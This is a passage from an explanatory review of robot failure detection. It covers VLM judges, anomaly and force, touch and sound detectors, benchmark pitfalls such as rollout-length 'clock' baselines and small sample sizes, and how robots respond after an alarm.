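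Every specialist scored below its base model, though two of the differences are too small to be meaningful. Guardian nearly tied with its base model only when the test included two sources that Guardian's developers had published; without them, it scored 0.596 and its base model 0.639. The extra training apparently taught the specialists to recognise failures in one collection of recordings but made them somewhat worse at judging recordings from elsewhere.

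RoboFAC-7B had learned to answer "failure" almost every time. On a balanced set of 60 recordings from its own developers' data, it gave that answer for all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes. Its published accuracy of 80.6% came from a test set in which about 80% of the attempts were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well.

### A tendency to assume success

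The stronger general models seem to err in the other direction, by missing failures, which is worse for anyone near the robot. On a source that contained only failures, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 40% of them and Gemma 73%. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning Gemma wrote before answering, and found that it often mentioned something doubtful but still concluded that the task had succeeded. In one case of a failed stack, Gemma wrote, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another, the robot had dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible in it.

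This reading was informal and covered one model, so it can't establish how common the bias is. The reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so the errors don't seem to come from too little of it.

They also had the impression that the models usually detected when a robot handled the wrong object but often missed slips and grippers that closed on nothing. People may be better at noticing these failed grasps, since viewers in the video study by Violette and colleagues lost confidence in a robot that failed to grasp a bottle but not in one that threw away the wrong object. A VLM might therefore be most useful for smooth, plausible mistakes that a person in the room would overlook.

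Slips are hard to detect partly because the important detail may fill only a few dozen pixels. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash first choose the region of the image that would settle the question and then judge a crop of that region. Its balanced accuracy rose only from 0.773 to 0.797, as cropping corrected 223 wrong answers but made 160 right answers wrong. Taking a majority vote of the three best models helped about as little and roughly tripled the cost.

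FailBench uses finished recordings, so it doesn't measure whether a VLM can raise an alarm in time. During a task, the model has less evidence because it can't yet see the final image, which often shows whether the object arrived. The models also received only images, although four of the sources included force or sound recordings.

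## Harmless surprises and failures that look normal

The main objection to treating failures as anomalies is that they are different things. A fly on the table makes the camera image unusual without stopping the robot from doing its job, and a robot can fail while every image looks ordinary. A detector trained only on successful runs can raise a false alarm in the first case and miss the failure in the second.

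### Four kinds of rollout

The table sorts rollouts by whether the situation is familiar and whether the task succeeds.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar situation | The robot brings the usual mug to the usual table | The mug slowly slips from a grip that looks normal on camera |
| Unfamiliar situation | The robot brings the mug past a new poster | The robot knocks the mug against a suitcase that a visitor left in the way |

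An anomaly detector works as intended on familiar successes and unfamiliar failures. Unfamiliar successes cause false alarms, and familiar failures go undetected.

These two troublesome cases are common. Römer and colleagues altered the scene in 1,050 of their 1,500 simulated test rollouts. Their success rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scene as in training | 269 | 181 |
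| Altered scene | 430 | 620 |

A detector that raised an alarm in every altered scene and no others would catch 77% of the failures but also raise false alarms in 62% of the successes. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.58, not much better than guessing. Real detectors can do better because a rollout that starts in a familiar scene may become unfamiliar once something goes wrong. The two scores used in FIPER were higher on average for failures in familiar scenes than for successes in altered ones.

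Failures in familiar conditions also happen on real robots. Santhanam and colleagues tested a general-purpose policy on putting an apple-like object into a bowl. The robot was already holding the object and nobody interfered, but it failed in 11 of 25 attempts.

Some changes lead to failure more often than others. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) report in *EqC* that their policy succeeded in 84.6% of simulated rollouts with altered lighting and 83.0% with altered backgrounds, but only 39.0% when the robot started from an unfamiliar position. A detector that raised an alarm whenever the lighting changed would therefore be wrong about five times out of six.

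For people nearby, missed failures are usually worse than false alarms. If a robot stops for no reason, someone has to restart it. If it misses a slip, it may carry a tilting mug over someone's lap. People also notice false alarms and can complain about them, whereas a missed failure may stay unknown until it hurts someone. Suppose a failure has probability *p*, missing it does harm *M*, and a false alarm does harm *F*. Raising an alarm does less harm on average when

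*p* · *M* > (1 − *p*) · *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed failure is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the robot should stop whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1%. But false alarms do more harm if frequent alarms lead the owner to switch the detector off, so reducing them also matters for safety.

### Asking whether an anomaly matters

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, describe FIDeL, a detector that finds anomalies first and then asks a VLM whether they matter. It works in four steps:

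1. **Learn the normal appearance.** An image network divides each demonstration image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. For every patch at every stage of the task, FIDeL stores the average and standard deviation of these numbers across demonstrations.
2. **Match the current image.** FIDeL compares the new patches with the stored ones from each stage, dividing each difference by its usual spread. A method called optimal transport finds the pairing of patches with the lowest total cost. The anomaly score is the lowest cost at any stage, so the robot may work faster or slower than the demonstrator.
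3. **Locate the anomaly.** The costs of individual patches form a heatmap. Conformal prediction gives each patch its own threshold at each stage, and FIDeL flags the image if too many patches exceed theirs.
4. **Judge the anomaly.** The VLM receives a description of the task, the current image, the heatmap and a demonstration image from the matching stage. It decides whether the anomaly is harmless or a failure.

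To test this, the researchers recorded a dataset called BotFails. It covers six household tasks, such as pouring coffee and sorting groceries, and four industrial ones, such as soldering and measuring voltage. Some recordings contain harmless anomalies, such as a person walking in the background, and others contain failures, such as a spilled cup. A person controlled the arm remotely throughout, so the failures may differ from those of a learned policy.

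FIDeL's anomaly score reached an AUROC of 70.5% on BotFails, 5.3 points above logpZO's 65.2%. The complete system, including the VLM, improved failure-detection accuracy by 17.38 points over existing methods. The larger gain is plausible because the other anomaly detectors could not filter out harmless anomalies.

Rolland and colleagues also tested FIDeL on soldering by a learned policy. When they stopped counting alarms for harmless anomalies as correct, the share of normal images that raised no alarm fell by 23 points. The VLM recovered part of this loss. The complete system flagged 85.8% of the images with a failure and 25.2% of those without one.

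The VLM also introduces a new way to miss failures, because it can dismiss an anomaly that the first three steps found correctly. It can cancel alarms but never add them, so

share of failures caught = share flagged × share of flagged failures that the VLM confirms.

If FIDeL flags 90% of failures and the VLM confirms 85% of those, the system catches only 76.5% of failures. In one soldering rollout, the VLM removed several false alarms but also cancelled a few correct ones. It may be especially likely to cancel correct alarms for slips, since VLMs are weak at judging contact.

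FIDeL can also miss a failure before it reaches the VLM. Because FIDeL accepts a match with any stage, it may not flag a robot that presses the right buttons in the wrong order. For the same reason, an arm that stalls in a normal-looking position could keep a low anomaly score indefinitely. Optimal transport adds some tolerance for objects that have moved. This helps when a mug stands slightly left of its usual place, but it could hide the kind of failure Agia describes, in which a policy confidently puts an object in the wrong location.

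Whether an anomaly is harmless also depends on what the detector is meant to protect. FIDeL uses a VLM to check whether an anomaly threatens the task. A person walking in the background doesn't threaten the task, but the same person could be in danger when approaching a robot that carries hot tea. A VLM prompted only about the task might classify both anomalies as harmless.

### Watching the relations that matter

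Another way to ignore flies and posters is to measure only the objects involved in the task. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) tracks pairs such as gripper and cup, or cup and bowl. While the arm reaches for the cup, the cup's position relative to the gripper matters most, but during pouring, its position relative to the bowl matters more.

A VLM studies the successful demonstrations in advance, lists the relevant objects, and ranks how important each pair is at different moments. The policy learns to predict these rankings and the progress of the task alongside its movements, so the robot doesn't need the VLM while it works. At each step, a depth camera supplies the three-dimensional shape and position of each pair. For pair *k*, an RND detector calculates an anomaly score *s*_*k*, and the policy supplies an importance *r*_*k* between 0 and 1. RAFAIL raises an alarm if, for any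 pair,

*r*_*k* > 0.5 and *s*_*k* > θ_*k*,

where θ_*k* is a threshold set by conformal prediction.

The researchers tested it on a real arm that placed an object in a bowl, set a fallen cup upright, and poured a ball from a cup into a bowl. They moved objects and added clutter to provoke failures, and 135 of 178 rollouts failed. The counts below follow from their published rates.

| Detector | Failures caught, of 135 | False alarms, of 43 | Balanced accuracy |
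|---|---|---|---|
| RAFAIL | 79 | 5 | 73.4% |
| RAFAIL without the importance rule | 116 | 30 | 58.1% |
| RAFAIL's method applied to the whole scene | 55 | 23 | 43.6% |
| Action-chunk entropy, the best rival | 63 | 7 | 65.2% |

Measuring pairs instead of the whole scene evidently helped. The importance rule prevented 25 false alarms but also suppressed correct alarms in 37 failures, and RAFAIL missed 56 failures in total. On the pouring task, the detector caught 39 of 48 failures with the rule and 44 without it, with two false alarms either way. A designer could therefore drop the rule for pouring and keep it for the other tasks, where removing it caused many false alarms.

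RAFAIL was also weaker at detecting failures when the robot placed objects. It caught only 15 of 45, while an ordinary RND detector caught 24 with one false alarm. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in position can look like normal variation, and that RAFAIL may miss objects outside its list. A list drawn from successful demonstrations probably wouldn't include a child's hand. The detector also can't measure a contact force that doesn't change the visible shapes.

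### What makes a failure detectable

Detectors that use force readings instead of images can find some of those failures. Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, tested one on three industrial jobs. A learned policy plugged a cable into an electric stove, while conventional controllers drove screws into a battery housing and used sandpaper to polish aluminium parts. The anomaly score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error on the tool's position, velocity and force and, in the cable task, the gripper's opening.

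The table gives the AUROC for ten of the fourteen kinds of failure. The force range is the average difference between the highest and lowest force in a run.

| Task | Failure | AUROC | Force range, failed runs | Force range, normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabling | Misaligned plug | 0.98 | 11 N | 7 N |
| Cabling | Wrong connector | 0.98 | 11 N | 7 N |
| Cabling | Stove part out of position | 0.78 | 6 N | 7 N |
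| Screwing | Blocked hole | 0.96 | 31 N | 37 N |
| Screwing | No thread in the hole | 0.84 | 33 N | 37 N |
| Screwing | No screw | 0.52 | 27 N | 37 N |
| Polishing | Person pushes the arm | 0.93 | 36 N | 28 N |
| Polishing | Part displaced by up to 3 cm | 0.37 | 28 N | 28 N |
| Polishing | Rougher surface | 0.27 | 28 N | 28 N |
| Polishing | Wrong sandpaper | 0.14 | 32 N | 28 N |

The paper's summary reports AUROC values above 0.96 for cabling and screwing, but the detector did about that well on only four of five cabling failures and two of four screwing failures. In polishing, it reliably detected only severe disturbances. An AUROC below 0.5 means that failed runs tended to look more normal than successful ones. With the wrong sandpaper, the failed run looked more normal in 86% of pairs.

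Grambow and colleagues explain the poor polishing results by comparing the change in force with its normal variation. A simple model illustrates why this matters. If a score follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in normal runs, and a failure shifts the whole curve by Δ, then

AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Suppose a failure adds 4 N. With the variance of normal cabling runs, 3 N², σ is 1.7 N and the AUROC is about 0.95. With the variance of normal polishing runs, 28 N², σ is 5.3 N and the AUROC is only 0.70. The same failure is much harder to find in a job where the force always fluctuates.

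A failure can change the sensor readings a lot and still be hard to detect. The missing screw altered the force range more than any other screwing failure, yet the detector did little better than guessing. In the cabling task, the AUROC was 0.99 when the gripper failed to pick up a plug. One possible reason for the difference is that the cabling detector received the gripper's opening, which directly reveals an empty grasp, while the screwing detector had no equivalent reading.

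Some failures also take time to show. For the displaced stove part, the AUROC was 0.78 when the detector examined one second of data, but below 0.4 when it examined a fifth of a second or less. More training data didn't necessarily help. Across all the cabling failures, the AUROC was 0.86 with 10 demonstrations and 0.78 with 20. The researchers suggest that the additional demonstrations may have varied more or been of lower quality. When normal runs vary more, a subtle failure can more easily pass as normal.

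A learned policy that handles many objects in many ways tends to have this wide range. A force detector on a robot running such a policy should still register a hard collision but could easily miss a mug starting to slip.

### Touch and sound

A force sensor in the wrist is badly placed to detect that slip. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that wrist sensors measure the total load on the hand but cannot locate contacts at the fingers. *VISTA* (2026) adds that they miss forces that cancel out within the grip. If two fingers squeeze a mug from opposite sides with 10 N each, the sideways forces add up to zero at the wrist, and they still do if the grip weakens to 5 N each. The wrist also carries the mug's full weight while the mug slides steadily through the fingers, so the reading may hardly change until the mug falls.

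Touch sensors on the fingers measure the contact directly. According to the review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), they can give a warning before the mug moves by detecting incipient slip. This is when part of the contact surface comes loose while the rest still holds.

*SlipSense* (2026) describes a detector that combines pressure and vibration readings from the fingers. It detected 76% of slips within 23.1 milliseconds, including computing time. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels just over 1 cm in that time. The other 24% of slips took longer to detect or went undetected. Combining the readings also helps to prevent false alarms, because a change of grip alters the pressure without producing the vibration of a slip, and a nearby disturbance can cause vibration without changing the pressure.

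Touch sensing can also prevent a bad lift. *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026) describes a program that predicts, before the robot lifts an object, whether the grasp will hold. Adding touch to vision and joint readings improved the program's results by 10.5 percentage points, and with all three it did 32.5 points better than lifting without a check. For a robot that serves tea, rejecting a grasp is much safer while the mug is still on the counter.

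Sound can reveal events that the arm hides from the camera. Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023), in *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures*, trained a detector on 324 successful and failed attempts at pouring, pushing, stacking and similar actions. Adding a microphone to the colour and depth cameras raised the detector's F1 score from 0.77 to 0.87. Across 50 different selections of images from each recording, the average rose from 0.73 to 0.81, so the benefit didn't depend on one particular selection.

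However, extra sensors also pick up harmless surprises. In a longer trial by Inceoglu and colleagues, a container knocked against another during a successful placement. The version of the detector that used sound wrongly reported a failure, while the version with only cameras classified the action correctly. Slipping can also be harmless, since some tasks require a robot to let an object slide.

The sensors also need upkeep. *VISTA* lists fragility and heavy computation among the problems of camera-based touch sensors. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found that replacing low-cost touch pads changed their baseline readings. A detector calibrated on the old pad might flag every reading from the new one as an anomaly or miss weak slips, depending on the direction of the change.

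Even an accurate force reading can be ambiguous. *CoTacWAM* (2026) gives the example of inserting a plug, where resistance rises both when the plug seats properly and when it hits the edge of the socket. Its detector therefore examines the recent history of force and movement, and confirms a failure only if the score stays high for some time. This prevents alarms over brief bumps but delays genuine alarms.

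## How far reported detection rates can be trusted

A published detection rate depends on how the experimenters ran the rollouts as well as on the detector. FailBench found that one model had looked accurate because most of its original test recordings were failures. If successful rollouts end early and failed ones run until time is up, a program can also score well just by counting steps, a problem SAFE had to correct for.

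### A clock as a failure detector

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built such a program, which they call a clock. Its anomaly score is the number of steps since the rollout began. They set its threshold using the same calibration rollouts and procedure as for the detector they compared it with.

The lengths of the test rollouts determine the best score a clock can reach. Suppose it raises an alarm in every rollout that lasts longer than τ steps. Let *S*(τ) be the share of successful rollouts that have ended by step τ, and *F*(τ) the share of failed ones. The clock catches 1 − *F*(τ) of the failures and raises no alarm in *S*(τ) of the successes, so

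balanced accuracy = ½ · [1 − *F*(τ) + *S*(τ)] = ½ · [1 + *S*(τ) − *F*(τ)].

This is highest where the gap between *S* and *F* is largest, which gives the ceiling:

ceiling = ½ · (1 + largest gap).

In an invented test, five successes last 20, 24, 26, 30 and 44 steps, and five failures last 28, 50, 50, 50 and 50.

| Alarm after step | Successes ended | Failures ended | Gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
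| 26 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 44 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A clock that raises an alarm after 44 steps scores 0.9. But if the arm dropped a mug at step 10, the alarm would come about 35 steps later, which is nearly two seconds at 20 steps a second.

The ceiling uses the lengths of the test rollouts, which a real clock can't know in advance. The clock in the next table relies on calibration rollouts instead. So does FIPER, which combines an unfamiliarity score with a measure of how scattered the policy's plans are. The figures in the table are balanced accuracies.

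| Task | FIPER | Clock | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.759 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.992 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (PushT) | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.995 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. Its lead was clear on sorting and PushT, but the other two of these had only 20 test rollouts each. On stacking, it never raised an alarm because the successful calibration rollouts set its threshold too high.

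On PushT, the clock outperformed FIPER mostly by raising fewer false alarms. The clock caught all the failures and FIPER caught 98%, but FIPER raised an alarm in 56% of the successful rollouts, compared with 6% for the clock. Counting steps would therefore have avoided most of FIPER's false alarms, but this result doesn't show that FIPER merely waits for a rollout to run long.

To confirm that the stopping rule was responsible, Li and colleagues recorded 816 new simulated rollouts of a GR00T model. The clock scored 0.500 when every rollout ran for the full time, because all the rollouts were then the same length, and 0.965 when the same rollouts ended at the moment of success. They acknowledge that this result was nearly certain in advance, since every failure lasted the full time and the only open question was whether successes ended sooner.

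They also calculated the ceiling for 25 sets of rollouts published with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful rollouts also ran to the time limit. In one of these four, recorded on a real robot for SAFE, every rollout lasted exactly 50 steps, so the ceiling was 0.50. A high ceiling shows that length could account for much of a detector's score, but it doesn't prove that the detector uses length.

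Other researchers have found the same flaw. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000 by counting action chunks. In *Making two action heads agree* (2026), a step counter reached 0.997 on 1,664 simulated rollouts. The experimenters had chosen their main measure before seeing any scores, so they could not pick a more favorable one afterwards, but rollout length still distorted it. When they used only the first 100 steps of each rollout, their own score had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.53 for a simpler one.

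### Comparing rollouts at the same moment

*SAFE* scores each rollout only up to the length of the shortest one, which removes the clock's advantage within each task but discards much of the recording. On four of the five FIPER tasks, this method would keep only 16 to 24% of the maximum length.

Li and colleagues instead pick a moment and compare only the rollouts still running then. These have all lasted equally long, so a detector that only tracks elapsed time scores exactly 0.5. A quarter of the way through, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 on sorting, 0.601 on stacking, 0.533 on PushT and 0.669 on the pretzel. The PushT figure is compatible with guessing, and on the chair task too few successful rollouts were still running to calculate a figure. This test is harder than judging whole rollouts, because some robots that eventually failed may still have been doing well at that point,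 leaving little for a detector to find.

The choice of test can also change which detector looks best. On the sorting task, the researchers ranked five detectors and the clock by accuracy over whole rollouts, then by accuracy at the quarter mark. The order reversed in 14 of the 15 pairs. The reversal was less certain without the clock, so it doesn't establish which detector is best. Still, an engineer should be wary of choosing a detector by its whole-rollout score.

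Pooling results from several tasks can also inflate a detector's score, because some tasks fail much more often than others. In a simulated dataset published with SAFE, a predictor given only the task's identity and its failure rate in other rollouts had an AUROC of 0.843. A detector could therefore score well by recognising difficult tasks, without detecting any errors in the robot's behaviour. Reporting results for each task separately removes this advantage.

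### When elapsed time is good evidence

A robot can legitimately use elapsed time to detect failures. If it normally carries a mug across the room in 20 seconds and is still going after 40, something has probably gone wrong. Huang and colleagues deliberately gave ActProbe the elapsed time as an input. But an alarm based on time alone usually comes late, which is a problem for people nearby.

Time-weighted accuracy takes this into account. A caught failure earns

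1 − (step of the alarm ÷ maximum length of a rollout),

and a missed one earns nothing. A success earns 1 if it raises no alarm and 0 otherwise. The final figure is the average of the mean credit for failures and the mean credit for successes. If rollouts last up to 100 steps, catching a failure at step 30 earns 0.7, and catching it at step 90 earns 0.1.

| Task | FIPER, time-weighted | Clock, time-weighted |
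|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a pretzel | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.836 | 0.833 |

On time-weighted accuracy, the clock never significantly beat FIPER, and it was clearly worse on stacking and the pretzel. Li and colleagues had said in advance that they would count such a result in the measure's favour. However, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, a clock could have scored 0.646 on stacking and 0.570 on PushT, slightly more than FIPER.

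They also tested whether camera images reveal anything about failure that elapsed time doesn't. With the GR00T model, they compared only rollouts still running at the same moment and scored each by how much its images differed from those of successful rollouts. The AUROC was 0.73 a quarter of the way through, 0.76 halfway and 0.68 at three quarters, so the images contained evidence of failure beyond elapsed time.

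But a robot also has data on its own position and past movements. In a separate test on 1,248 rollouts, adding images to that data raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, less than the 0.02 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest useful improvement. The gain may have been small partly because the policy had already used the images to choose its movements, so the movements carried some of the same information.

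These tests measured whether detectors could predict that a rollout would eventually fail. Nobody had marked when the failures began, so the results can't show whether an alarm would have come in time to protect anyone. Agia also doesn't mark when failures begin, because judging each step would require separate criteria for every task.

### From simulation to a real arm

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) estimates when failures began and tests one method both in simulation and on a real arm. The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a policy's activations as thousands of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. A feature gets a name such as "bowl grasped" if that description is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active.

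The detector tracks which named features have been active recently and how often they switch on and off. It is trained on successful and failed rollouts, and raises an alarm when its score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. Because the features have names, their activity can also suggest what went wrong. For instance, the feature for closing the gripper may have become active before the one for the bowl being within reach.

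The table gives its results with the policy π0.5. On the real arm, one task was to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and the other was to stack two cups inside a third.

| Test | Failures | Successes | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks | 77 | 88 | 0.991 | 0.980 to 1.000 |
| Real arm, pot and lid | 11 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.44 to 0.95 |
| Real arm, cups | 14 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.86 |

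In simulation, the detector caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successes. On the real arm, its results were compatible with guessing. The best of several variants scored 0.84 with the pot and 0.70 with the cups, catching 8 of 11 failures and 8 of 14, with one false alarm in each task. The researchers had designed these variants in advance but chose the best ones from the results, which biases the figures somewhat upward. With the cups, the best variant caught every failure on the second cup but none on the first, because the first-cup attempts ended before the robot reached any state the detector had learned to recognise.

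Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gap to how long the failure lasted in each recording. On the real arm, an operator stopped the robot about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure. In their simulations with another policy, OpenVLA, failed rollouts ran to the time limit, and 64 to 66% of the frames showed the failure.

They checked whether the small number of real attempts could be the cause instead. When they trained the detector on equally few simulated rollouts, its median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because the check used OpenVLA and kept features they had named using the full simulated data. Other differences between simulation and reality could also have contributed. Either way, a detector that needs data from a long aftermath to recognize a failure is of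 little use to someone sitting beside the arm, because a dropped mug reaches their lap in a fraction of a second.

Most of the alarms in simulation also came after the failure had begun. With OpenVLA, only 7 to 21% of the alarms from one version of the detector came before the failure began. For a similar detector that used the raw activations, the share was 29 to 38% on two of the three groups of tasks. Ahmed and colleagues consider the lower share a strength, because an alarm before anything has gone wrong may be responding to some irrelevant difference between rollouts. But it limits the detector's use for preventing accidents, since at least roughly four in five alarms could only reduce the damage.

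The detector was still much faster than a rule based on the length of successful rollouts. Its typical delay after the onset of failure was 10 to 28 steps, depending on the tasks and the policy, compared with 49 to 158 for the rule. At 20 steps a second, those delays are 0.5 to 1.4 seconds and 2.5 to 7.9 seconds. The real delays may be longer, because if a robot never reached some stage of the task, the labeled onset could be as late as the step by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached that stage. A stalled arm might have been in trouble well before then.

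### When failures are rare

Even an accurate detection rate can mislead if the robot fails less often at home than in the test. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successes. The table shows the results over 1,000 tasks.

| Failures in 1,000 tasks | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 25 | 94% |
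| 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | about 50 | about 14% |

Balanced accuracy is 0.875 in every row. With a better policy, fewer failures go undetected, but most of the remaining alarms are false, and the owner may start to ignore them. Experimenters often arrange for about half the test rollouts to fail, as in the first row, because collecting enough failures would otherwise take a long time.

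The false-alarm rate may also be higher than intended. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set several detectors to raise false alarms in 5% of successful simulated rollouts. On new rollouts, a detector that measured how long the gripper had barely moved raised false alarms in about 7%, and a detector modelled on SAFE averaged 26.5%. At 26.5%, the robot in the last row would raise about 262 false alarms to catch 8 failures, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct.

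They also calculated how many false alarms a detector can afford if each alarm makes the robot stop, reset and start again. With *p* the share of rollouts that fail,

affordable false-alarm rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · (saving per failure ÷ cost per false alarm).

In one test, 13.7% of rollouts failed, so the ratio of failures to successes, *p*/(1 − *p*), was 0.159. The gripper-based detector caught 88% of failures, on average 87 steps before the time limit. If a typical successful rollout takes a tenth as much effort as a reset, this saved the equivalent of 0.079 resets per failure. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to reset and repeat a task it would have completed. The break-even false alarm rate was therefore 0.159 · 0.079 / 1.24, or about 1% of successes, but the actual rate was 7%. Even a detector that identified every failure at the first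 step would break even at a false alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3% of successes.

This calculation counts only lost time. The simulated failures were all rollouts that ran out of time, and none could hurt anyone. If a missed failure might scald a person, a higher false-alarm rate could easily be worthwhile. But the calculation shows that a robot doing harmless chores may work faster without a detector.

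### How many failures a safety claim needs

A detector that has never missed a failure may simply not have faced many. If its true miss rate is *m*, and failures are independent, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, this chance must be no more than 5% when *m* is 1%:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 299.

The requirement grows quickly after a single miss.

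| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed with no misses | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Many hardware tests are far smaller. The two real-robot tasks used to test FIPER had 10 failures each. Catching all 10 on one task would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. On the stove task, 8 of 11 failures were caught, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 56%.

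SAFE's real-robot recordings are an exception, with 288 failures in one set and 906 in another. If a detector missed no more than three of the 906, that result could support a claim that it misses less than 1% of failures, but the 906 failures come from only 13 tasks.

Failures on the same task tend to resemble each other, so 300 drops of the same mug provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated failures. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used simulated rollouts that were variations on ten basic tasks. Their 95% interval for the number of extra resets per completed task with the gripper-based detector was 0.03 to 0.14 when they treated each rollout as independent, but it widened to between 0.02 and 0.28 when they allowed for similarities within each task.

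Small calibration sets add uncertainty too. For versions of STAC, Li and colleagues found that the typical 95% interval for balanced accuracy was 0.19 wide when they treated the threshold as fixed, and 0.27 wide when they accounted for how the threshold could vary with different calibration rollouts.

When there are few test rollouts, it is also easier to choose settings that just happen to score well on them. FIPER's published settings were the ones that worked best on the test rollouts. When Li and colleagues chose the settings using half of these rollouts and tested them on the other half, time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average, and by 0.15 on the small pretzel test.

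Testing how well the detector protects people nearby would require all 299 failures to be dangerous ones. The hypothetical household robot with 36.5 dangerous failures a year would need more than eight years to produce that many. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would produce them in about three days, but it would expose 1,000 households to a detector with an unknown miss rate. Engineers could instead stage dangerous failures in a laboratory, but they would then have to show that the detector catches natural ones equally well.

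## What happens after an alarm, and protections that need none

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot or a person then does something that works. For each dangerous failure,

chance of preventing harm = chance of an alarm in time × chance that the response works.

If a detector catches 80% of dangerous failures in time and the response works in half of those cases, together they prevent harm in only 40% of dangerous failures. The response to a false alarm can also hurt someone who was in no danger.

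### Stopping, retreating, retrying and calling for help

Stopping is the simplest response. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, and the brakes halt the arm. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the arm under control before the power goes off. In a category 2 stop, the motors slow the arm under control and then stay powered to hold it still. An arm carrying a full mug of tea should normally slow down under control, because an abrupt halt can spill the tea.

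None of these stops frees a hand caught in the gripper, as in the Moscow chess accident, but a robot that opened its gripper at every alarm would drop the mug. Designers face the same choice for power cuts, when springs can either keep the gripper closed on a mug or a finger, or open it and release whatever it holds. Holding a hot mug still above someone's lap is safe only while the grip lasts, and after a slip it may not last.

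A robot that balances on legs can't simply switch off, because it could fall. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", including two-legged and four-legged ones. If a humanoid carrying tea loses power, both the falling robot and the spilled tea could hurt a person nearby. To prevent this, the robot would have to stay powered and keep its balance, or put the mug down and crouch before switching off, which takes time and working software.

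Retreating moves the arm away from a person in front of it, but possibly towards someone behind it. Retracing the last few movements is often safer than taking a new route, since that space was free a moment ago. But if the gripper has caught a sleeve, any retreat pulls the person along.

Retrying makes sense when the mug is still standing where it was and nobody is close. Otherwise it can make things worse, as it often did for the models in LIBERO-RECOVER.

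Calling a person is slow, and it brings that person to a machine that has just gone wrong. Many of the workers in Layne's records died while clearing jams or troubleshooting. A robot that calls for help therefore needs to stay stopped until the person has moved away and deliberately restarted it. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers protection from unexpected start-up.

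### Pausing, nudging and starting again

Santhanam and colleagues tested a sequence of simple responses on two real arms. Their detector compares each image from a camera on the arm's wrist with stored images from normal runs, and raises an alarm if even the most similar one is too different. The robot then tries three responses, moving on to the next only if the anomaly persists:

1. It pauses for 4 to 5 seconds, so that a person or object in the way can move.
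2. It moves the arm by about 2 cm in a random direction. This may free the arm from an awkward position, and it gives the camera a slightly different view in case the alarm was false.
3. It returns to a starting position and tries again. A statistical model chooses a position similar to those from which the policy has succeeded before.

In the first experiment, an arm fixed to a table had to reach a door handle. Its policy, trained in simulation, succeeded in 16 of 25 undisturbed runs. The experimenters then put a hand or an object in front of the handle, or started the arm where its camera couldn't see the handle. The robot failed in all 20 disturbed trials without the detector, but succeeded in 15 of 20 with the detector and the three responses.

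The second experiment used the bowl task described earlier and a general-purpose policy called Octo. The experimenters covered the camera or the bowl, or removed, shook or overturned the bowl, and undid each disturbance after 5 to 8 seconds. Success rose from 12 of 25 trials to 15 of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was little room for improvement, because the policy succeeded in only 14 of 25 trials without disturbances.

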